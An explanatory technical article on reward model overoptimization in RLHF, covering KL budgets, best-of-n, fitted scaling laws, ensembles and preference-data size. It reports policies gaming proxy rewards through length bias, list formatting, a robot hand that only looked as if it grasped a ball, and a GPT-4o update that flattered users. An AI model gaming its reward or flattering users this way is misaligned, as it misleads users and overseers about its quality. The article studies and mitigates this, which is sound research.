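# How reward model size, preference data and policy size shift the onset of reward overoptimization

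## Reward models, optimization budgets and the peak in quality

Developers can't write a formula for helpfulness, so they collect human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. This failure, called reward model overoptimization, is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

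The policy is the model that writes the answers. The proxy reward model, or proxy, is the learned scorer that supplies the policy's reward, and its score stands in for the quality that developers care about. Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course on training from human feedback that an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts. However, the higher reward no longer corresponds to greater user satisfaction.

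### From comparisons to a score

A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to a prompt is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model began as a language model that could already summarize. They added a final layer that outputs one number and trained the whole model to give the preferred summary the higher number.

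The link between numbers and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It puts the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, a lead of two points 88%. For a prompt x, training minimizes

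loss = −log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) )

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is close to zero where the better answer leads by a wide margin, and large where the scores come out in the wrong order. Only differences count, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, points out: add five to every score and every prediction stays the same. A proxy score of 3 therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero.

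The resulting reward model has flaws because it has limited capacity and learns from a modest number of noisy comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of answers. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Some flaws are systematic. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias toward length does little harm when the model ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters once a policy can raise its score by writing longer ones.

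### Spending the budget

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to optimize a policy against a proxy. In each round, the policy generates answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used theirs to keep the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

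Best-of-n draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, and that even best-of-4 brought a significant gain in human preference.

Both methods move the distribution of answers away from where it started, and researchers usually measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer sampled from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A KL budget is a cap on this divergence.

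OpenAI gives a more concrete interpretation of the KL divergence. If someone samples from the starting policy until an answer falls in a chosen set, and keeps that answer, the KL divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the set's probability under that policy. It is 0.69 nats when the set is the top half of answers and 6.9 nats when it is the top thousandth. Each additional nat therefore means being about 2.7 times as selective.

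Keeping the best of n draws is roughly like insisting on the top 1/n of answers, which would cost log n. It is a little less strict, because the best of ten draws sometimes falls outside the top tenth. The formula that Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote takes account of this:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula with one integral. Each possible answer has a rank u from 0 to 1 by proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the winning draws is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

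| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The correction soon settles near 1, and from then on every added nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 buys only four more nats. Ten nats is a figure of some interest, because in the settings that OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically got about that far before the true objective began to fall. Reinforcement learning can also go very much further. One deliberately overoptimized policy from the summarization project sat at about 250 nats, a distance that best-of-n could reach only with something like 10¹⁰⁹ draws. (A nat spent by one method does not buy the same thing as a nat spent by the other, which is a complication for later.)

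The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and gives a counterexample to exactness, a model with only two equally likely outputs. However large n is, the most that can happen is that the distribution settles on the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The two nearly agree when n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is usually true for paragraph-length answers but may not be for one-word replies.

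The formula does not depend on the proxy, which makes it convenient for comparing reward models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this to put all its reward models under the same optimization pressure at a given n. The paper also computes the whole best-of-n curve, for every n up to 256, from a single batch of 256 answers per prompt. It sorts the answers by proxy score, calculates each one's chance of having the highest score in a random draw of n, and uses these chances as weights to average the answers' quality.

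### A large reward model in place of people

Detecting the decline requires a second score that isn't used in the optimization. Ideally, people would provide this score. But fitting a curve requires measurements at many levels of optimization for many proxies, the differences are often small, and each measurement needs many labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of collecting new human labels by using a reward model's score as the ground truth, or gold reward. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimized policies against a proxy alone, then scored the results with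 both the proxy and the gold model. They set the zero of every reward model at the starting policy's average score, so a gold reward above zero means an improvement over the starting policy.

As KL divergence increases, the proxy and gold scores both rise from zero. The gold score then flattens, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula with two coefficients, alpha for the early gain and beta for the later loss, fits the gold score well.

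*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines R(K) as the gold reward earned by the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among all those whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. R rises with K up to a peak budget, K*, and then falls. Overoptimization is this decline past K*. The design has changed little in four years, but the models have grown. The paper uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

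A gap opens between the proxy and gold reward curves before the gold curve peaks. Studies that define the onset of exploitation as the first measurable gap will therefore report a smaller optimization budget at onset than studies that define it as the peak, even on identical data.

Beyond the peak, the policy produces outputs that the proxy has little basis for judging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. At 250 nats, for example, the summarizer turned a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics into a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share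 of the rent used the same style and many of the same phrases, and also ended with a plea for help. The summaries kept the gist of each post, but the reward model gave high scores to a style that no reader would want.

### What the gold model leaves out

This kind of experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a gold model, but it cannot measure how far the gold model departs from human preferences. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and trace the unmeasured error to labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their example is a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

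The size of the gap is hard to determine. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model agreed with held-out human choices 75.2% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement may be noise that no scorer could predict, since people often disagree with each other.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's scores as the truth, but those scores can be plainly wrong by any human standard. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimization. But the best of 30,000 was a definition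 of a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.

Errors that the proxy and gold models share are more worrying. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the synthetic results might not carry over to people. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold score keeps rising after human ratings would have started to fall, so the measured peak probably comes too late. Comparisons between proxies under one gold model are more reliable than the absolute number of nats at which any of them peaks, provided that the shared errors do not grow with proxy size.

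### Location, height and steepness

The claim that a larger reward model "reduces overoptimization" can mean that gold reward peaks at a larger KL divergence, that it reaches a higher peak, or that it falls more slowly after the peak.

The height of the peak, its location and the steepness of the fall after it can change separately. If a better proxy doubled the gold gain at every KL divergence, the peak would be twice as high and the fall twice as steep, but the location would not move. If it instead stretched the curve sideways, so that each level of gold reward came at twice the KL divergence, the peak would come twice as late at the same height, and the fall would be half as steep per nat. The peak might also come later and be followed by the same drop, so that the better proxy only delays the decline. How much a delay helps depends on the optimizer. Moving the peak from 6 nats to 10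 protects someone who uses best-of-n almost completely, since few people will draw 60,000 answers to one prompt. It protects a reinforcement learning run less, because the run can cross the same four nats by training for longer.

Developers of real systems care about this because they have no gold curve. The proxy score keeps rising after quality peaks, so a run that has gone too far looks like one that is going well. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model had begun to endorse nearly anything users told it. Part of its reward came from a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests and trials with users looked good, and only some expert testers said the model felt off.

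Without a gold score, a developer can pay for new human ratings during training, or set a KL budget in advance and stop when training reaches it. Setting that budget requires guessing where quality will peak. If the peak moves predictably with the size of the proxy reward model, the number of comparisons it was trained on and the size of the policy, small experiments can inform the guess. If the steepness of the quality curve changes predictably too, they can also indicate how much quality a wrong guess would lose.

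## How reward model size moves the peak

Most of what researchers know about proxy size comes from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. It used models from the era of GPT-3 (2020) that are small by 2026 standards, with 1.2 billion parameters in the policy and 6 billion in the gold model. But its proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, a wider range than in any of the later experiments described below, and the literature review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites the 2022 paper for the trend.

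### One policy, many proxies

Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on answers that people had written for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. They trained every proxy on the same 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and kept another 10,000 labelled pairs for checking the proxies. Then they optimized the same policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 is an improvement of half a standard deviation.

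The trend did not hold for two further proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which hardly beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices. The researchers left them out, so the laws below apply to proxies that have learned at least something about what the gold model prefers.

### Two fitted laws

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The root is a convenient unit because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes to a policy, a change twice as large costs four times as many nats. With R for the gold reward, α for alpha and β for beta, the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are

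best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n law expands to α√KL − β·KL. The gain grows with the square root of the divergence and the loss grows in proportion to the divergence, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. The reinforcement learning law has the same gain term, but its loss grows more slowly. Going from d = 10 to d = 20 doubles the amount subtracted from α in the best-of-n law, but raises it by only about 30% in the reinforcement learning law. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so comparing coefficients between the two methods is not very informative.

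The researchers found both laws by trying various formulas on their curves and keeping the ones that worked, rather than deriving them from theory, so it matters how well the formulas predict data that played no part in the choice. Best-of-n provides a good test because they chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curves fitted to the early data predicted the later gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula. They also mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

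The reinforcement learning law certainly fails near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which cures the problem, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law with a third coefficient, γ:

R = d(α − βd^γ)

The best fits had small values of γ. When γ is small, d^γ is close to a constant plus a multiple of log d, so the power law gives nearly the same curve as the logarithmic law but needs an extra parameter. The paper therefore uses the logarithmic law. The power law is still useful for thinking about the curve's shape, since it becomes the best-of-n law at γ = 1 and approaches the reinforcement learning law when γ is close to 0.

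### What a larger proxy changes

Beta falls smoothly as the proxy grows, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Under best-of-n, alpha also changes smoothly with size. The trends are roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in proxy size shifts a coefficient by about the same amount. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same alpha for every proxy and vary only beta.

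A constant alpha has a simple geometric meaning. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and the gold reward equals alpha, so the fitted curves for all the proxies cross at 1 nat. After that they fan out, with the larger proxies on top. A larger proxy therefore doesn't help much at the beginning of a reinforcement learning run. It helps later, when the policy has moved a long way and the smaller proxy's errors have begun to cost more. (Before 1 nat the formula puts the proxies in the reverse order, which is best taken as another sign that it doesn't hold there.)

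The trend can't be extended indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beta starts at 0.125 and drops by 0.0125 with every tenfold increase in proxy size. After ten such increases beta reaches zero, and a law with a beta of zero has no peak. This doesn't show that a proxy of that size would be impossible to overoptimize against, because any declining straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches zero somewhere, and the experiment gives no evidence about what happens beyond the sizes tested. The largest proxy was already half the size of the gold model, so the set-up left little room for larger ones.

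The laws also leave out the proxy's own score, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula. When they fitted the same formulas to the proxy scores anyway, beta was much lower, and the fits still underestimated the scores at high KL, where the proxy score seems to rise roughly in proportion to d. The fitted laws predict where gold reward peaks for a proxy of a given size, but they do not predict onset if onset is defined as the first measurable gap between proxy and gold.

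### Where the peak sits

The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β) and has height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1). The bracketed term in the law equals β there, so the height is βd*.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
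| Peak location d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Peak budget in nats | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Peak gold reward | α²/(4β) | βd* |
| Gold reward back to zero at | 4 times the peak budget | about 7.4 times the peak budget |

(Anyone checking these against the paper should know about a slip there. The caption to its plot of predicted maximum best-of-n scores prints α/(2β), which is the location of the peak and not its height.)

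In both laws, the peak's location depends only on the ratio of alpha to beta, but its height depends on more than that ratio, so the two can move by different amounts.

As an invented example, if alpha is 0.5 in best-of-n and a larger proxy cuts beta from 0.125 to 0.1, the peak moves from d = 2 to d = 2.5, or from 4 to 6.25 nats. Reaching it then takes about 1,400 samples instead of about 150. The gold reward at the peak rises from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 25%.

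Most of this gain does not require the extra samples. At the old budget of 4 nats, the larger proxy already reaches 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Moving to the new peak adds only 0.025 and takes more than nine times as many samples, so a developer who upgrades the proxy without raising the budget loses little.

For reinforcement learning with an α/β of 3, again an invented figure, the peak budget is exp(4), or about 55 nats. If a larger proxy cuts β by 10% without changing α, the ratio rises to 3.33, the peak budget nearly doubles to about 106 nats, and the peak gold reward rises by about 26%. Under best-of-n, the same cut would raise the peak budget by 23% and the peak gold reward by 11%.

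The exponential dependence that moves the peak so far also makes it hard to predict. Suppose someone estimates beta 10% too low and trains to the predicted peak of 106 nats, when quality actually peaks at 55. The policy still keeps 93% of the best available gain, because the curve is so flat around the peak. Under this law, it is therefore easier to predict reliably how much reward a run can earn than when it should stop.

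### The same hump at every size

Now measure d in units of d*, so that x = d/d* is 1 at the peak, and measure gold reward as a share of its peak value. The two laws become

best-of-n: 2x − x²

reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

Rescaling each proxy's curve by its own peak removes alpha and beta, so proxies of every size have exactly the same curve. Since KL is the square of d, a policy at twice the KL at the peak has an x of about 1.41.

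| KL as a multiple of the peak budget | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | below zero | 0% |

Under these fits, a larger proxy makes the hump wider and taller without changing its basic form. However large the proxy, a policy that reaches 4 times the peak budget by best-of-n, or about 7.4 times by reinforcement learning, is back at its starting score, and further optimization makes it worse than the unoptimized policy. The table also suggests that a developer who knows the peak only to within a factor of two does better to stop early, because a policy stopped at half the peak budget scores higher than one taken to double it.

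Whether the larger proxy makes the decline gentler depends on whether one measures the overshoot in nats or relative to the peak budget. In the best-of-n example, going 4 nats past the peak lowers gold reward by 0.086 with the smaller proxy and by only 0.049 with the larger one. Going to double the peak budget lowers it by 0.086 with the smaller proxy and 0.107 with the larger. If optimizers grow stronger in proportion to the peak budget, they lose the same share of the gain, but the absolute loss is larger because the gain at the peak is larger.

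The hump's unchanging shape follows from the choice of formula and is not a discovery about reward models. Each law has two coefficients, which are just enough to set the hump's width and height. With no third coefficient to capture a change of shape, the fitted hump would have the same shape at every proxy size even if the proxies' actual curves differed. The good fits are some evidence that the shapes didn't differ much over the range that Gao and colleagues measured, but for best-of-n this range is short. If a proxy's gold reward peaks at 6 nats, the law predicts that its gains vanish at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion draws per prompt. The experiment stopped at 10 nats, where the law still predicts more than 90% of the peak gain. The loss of the entire gain at 4 times the peak budget is therefore pure extrapolation for such a proxy.

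A direct test would be to fit the power law separately for each proxy size and compare the values of γ. If γ stayed the same, the rescaled curves would coincide, meaning that the larger proxy had only stretched the curve and raised its peak. A different γ would change the curve's shape. With γ = 0.5, for example, the gains would vanish at about 5 times the peak budget. The 2022 paper describes γ only as small in the best fits for reinforcement learning, which doesn't show whether it varies with proxy size.

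### Tests with open models

Gao and colleagues saw similar curves when they repeated the work on WebGPT's question-answering task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) is the closest outside replication. It used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter gold model was trained on human preferences collected for AlpacaFarm, an open toolkit for simulating training from human feedback. Under best-of-n, the gold curves for the three proxy sizes followed a trend similar to the one in Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper.

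They reproduced the pattern but not the law, since they fitted no coefficients and tested only three sizes. With clean labels, they found overoptimization difficult to observe within 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, so for this comparison they made the proxies' task harder by flipping a quarter of the labels, which is about how often human judges disagree. This brings the experiment closer to practice, but the size trend they show is for proxies trained on labels with 25% errors.

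In the same experiments, Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed, and optimized against each one separately. Some led to overoptimization and others did not. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out comparisons, which one would expect to be the worst, was among those that did not, while proxies with lower losses did. The smooth curve for each size hides these differences because it averages over such proxies, whereas a developer usually trains against just one.

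Other open-model studies provide little evidence on how proxy size moves the peak. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, both from the OPT family of open models. They used only one proxy size, so the study confirms that there is a peak but does not show whether it moves. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes and found that one formula relating peak gold reward to the number of comparisons fits well at all three, but they did not fit how the peak's location depends on size. They also stopped at 8,192 draws, or 8 nats, and took the best result up to that point as the peak, which would miss any true peak further out.

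Developers often retrain the proxy as the policy changes, and the size effect seems to persist when they do. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round they collected fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new proxy and optimized the policy again. Proxies that started from 160-million-parameter models consistently led to higher gold scores than proxies that started from 70-million-parameter models. This supports the direction of the trend, but the larger models were only a little more than twice the size of the smaller ones and the policy had only 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't establish how steep the trend is.

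Experiments with reward models closer in size to those of working systems lack a gold curve. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, even after a correction for style. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer lengths stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while the difference on coding benchmarks was less than 1%.

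This looks like the size trend, with the policy exploiting the smaller reward model's length bias sooner. But a single benchmark score at the end of a fixed recipe can't distinguish a later peak from a higher one, or show whether the policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter model had passed its peak. Reward models that did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model accuracy, also did not always produce better policies, and *Nemotron-Cascade* puts more weight on how easily a policy can exploit a particular reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that larger language-model judges bring gains too, though less evenly when the judge reasons before it answers.

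### Several proxies instead of a larger one

A larger proxy requires a larger pretrained model, and pretraining is expensive. Coste and colleagues therefore tried the cheaper approach of fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model on the same data, with different random seeds, and using them together as an ensemble. The idea is that if a quirk makes one proxy score an answer too highly, the other four may not share it.

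They combined the five scores in three ways. The simplest is to average them, but one member that scores an answer far too high can still pull the average up. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, so an answer gets a high reward only if every member scores it highly. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores, so answers that the members score differently lose reward.

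If an ensemble helps only by compensating for the weakness of small proxies, its advantage should shrink as the proxies grow. Coste and colleagues compared each ensemble with single proxies of the same size, all trained on data with 25% label noise. The table gives the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's final answer had the higher gold score.

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, 12,500 draws | PPO |
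|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

The advantage of ensembles doesn't shrink as proxies get larger, and under best-of-n it is greatest for the largest proxies, which are about the size of the policy. Ensembles therefore seem to add to the gains from larger proxies, at least up to 1.3 billion parameters. Under PPO, policies moved more slowly when trained against the largest proxies, so the researchers ran those for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. Comparing proxy sizes at a fixed number of steps would have mixed up the quality of the proxy with how far the policy had moved.

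The experiments by Coste and colleagues don't settle whether ensembles change the shape of the curve or only move the peak. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores produced no decline in gold reward, while a plain average still led to one when the labels were noisy. But these runs ended at 8.4 nats, so they could not have shown a peak at 9 nats. PPO goes much further out, and the two conservative scores reduced the decline there without removing it. Removing it also took a small penalty for KL divergence. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop the decline, and lost a good deal of gold reward as a result. With the ensemble and the small penalty together, gold reward held steady even when training was extended to 10,000 steps. This isn't evidence against a later peak either, because a KL penalty holds the policy back.

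The benefit of combining proxy reward models still depends on their size when the proxies are retrained. In the four-round experiments of Wolf and colleagues, increasing proxy size from 70 to 160 million parameters helped most when the policy optimized the average or minimum of the proxies from all rounds so far. Combining the smaller proxies had brought little benefit. Combining large proxies may not require running many complete models at once. Ahmed and colleagues got about the same gold reward from one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate output layers as from three complete models, taking the lowest score in both cases.

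Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic. They trained proxies of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters on human preferences rather than labels from a synthetic judge, and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. For each size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. When one proxy picked the best of n answers, proxies from a different pretraining run gave that answer a clearly lower score than the first proxy did. This gap persisted as the proxies got larger. Even at 3 billion parameters, then, part of a policy's gain in reward is specific to the proxy used to optimize it.

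Ensembles are useful because their members differ in pretraining. During reinforcement learning against a single proxy, the larger reward model's score often fell while the proxy's own score was still rising. With ensembles of separately pretrained members, it fell only when the members were the smallest size. Larger proxies and more diverse ensembles both seem to delay the decline. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies and may have shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used an independent language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers, and its comparisons showed more decline.

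The members of an ensemble can also share the same errors. With proxies of 770 million parameters, training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about half, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length. In both cases the members pretrained from scratch mostly rewarded the same change, so neither averaging their scores nor penalising disagreement could discourage it. Eisenstein and colleagues ran these checks at a single proxy size, so their experiments don't show whether a larger proxy would have avoided rewarding the lists and padding.

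## How the amount of preference data moves the peak

A developer who can't afford a larger proxy can buy more preference comparisons instead. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxies on datasets of different sizes and optimized the same policy against each. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. However, alpha and beta varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the paper gives no law relating either one to the amount of data.

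### The first 2,000 comparisons

A proxy that gives both answers in every pair a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues found that training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and policies optimized against them gained little gold reward. Above 2,000, all the proxies improved with more data. Larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving. The researchers note that this shared threshold contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to their set-up.

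A small dataset also means few training steps, which might have explained the slow start. Training proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons tested this, since it takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. The loss ended at 0.684 and the gold score did not change. Improving the proxies therefore required new comparisons rather than more passes over the old ones.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss came from a larger model or from more data. If so, a developer could estimate a proxy's robustness without optimizing against it. They compared the held-out loss of many proxies with the gold score of best-of-1,000 and found weak support. But among the five proxies that Coste and colleagues trained with different random seeds, loss did not predict which ones led to overoptimization.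 Loss may still help compare proxies that differ greatly in size or data, even if it does not distinguish near-identical ones.

Coste and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, using 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and flipping a quarter of the labels. They saw a trend similar to the 2022 one under both best-of-n and PPO. Their ensembles added to the gains from more data.

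Studies of reward model accuracy find less benefit from large datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examines four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and finds that, for most datasets and tasks, about 10,000 examples or a tenth of the data is enough, whatever the size of the reward model. The composition of the data may matter more than its amount. The paper also cites two projects in which accuracy kept improving with more data. In one, each doubling of the data added 1.1% to accuracy up to 65,000 examples, and in the other, accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million. But accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of answers, whereas optimization selects the answers that the proxy overrates. A few thousand more comparisons could correct some of those errors and barely change the average.

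### Choosing among answers with M comparisons

Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for the effect of preference data in September 2026. They derived it from a very simple model of alignment that does not include language.

The model starts with a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs of answers to compare without knowing the gold rewards or the prompt, and sees only the results of the comparisons. The policy then picks an admissible answer. Its KL divergence from a starting policy that is independent of the rewards can be at most K nats.

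The policy's average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Ignoring constants, the achievable gain is of order √min{log M, K}, so the smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The gain grows with the square root of K when data is plentiful and the KL budget is the constraint, and with the square root of log M when the KL budget is large enough that data is the constraint.

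The proof treats the two constraints separately. For the KL budget, it uses the fact that the starting policy picks answers without regard to reward, so the reward of its pick is Gaussian. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far K nats of divergence can raise the average of a Gaussian quantity. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This minimum grows with the square root of K, as the alpha term in the fitted laws does.

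M comparisons include at most 2M different answers. Given the data, the expected reward of any other answer is just the average, so picking one brings no expected gain. Of the compared answers, about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. Even if their gold rewards were known exactly, the best choice would be the highest, and the highest of m independent Gaussian draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m) in expectation.

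These arguments show only that no policy can do better. Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close. They set aside about √(2M) answers and compare every pair of them once, which takes about M comparisons. If the labels are free of errors, the comparisons reveal the full ranking. If they are noisy, the share of comparisons that each answer wins gives an approximate ranking, and the reward lost through mistakes shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws about eᴷ of the admissible ranked answers at random and returns the one with the highest rank. Choosing one of s answers in this way costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is about

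σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

This differs from the upper bound because comparing every pair limits the data to only √(2M) answers. But taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm, so for large M the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2.

### The experiment

The law's prediction about K was already familiar from 2022, so Aouad and colleagues focused on M. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and had their 70-billion-parameter gold model label them, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of this data, starting at 600 comparisons.

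To measure the effect, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they computed the average gold reward of best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 answers to make those with high proxy scores more probable. With an unlimited pool of answers, tilting would give the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

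For each set-up, they used ten proxies, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitted the peak gold reward with a straight line in √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share of the variation each fit explains, for four of the ten set-ups.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
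| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

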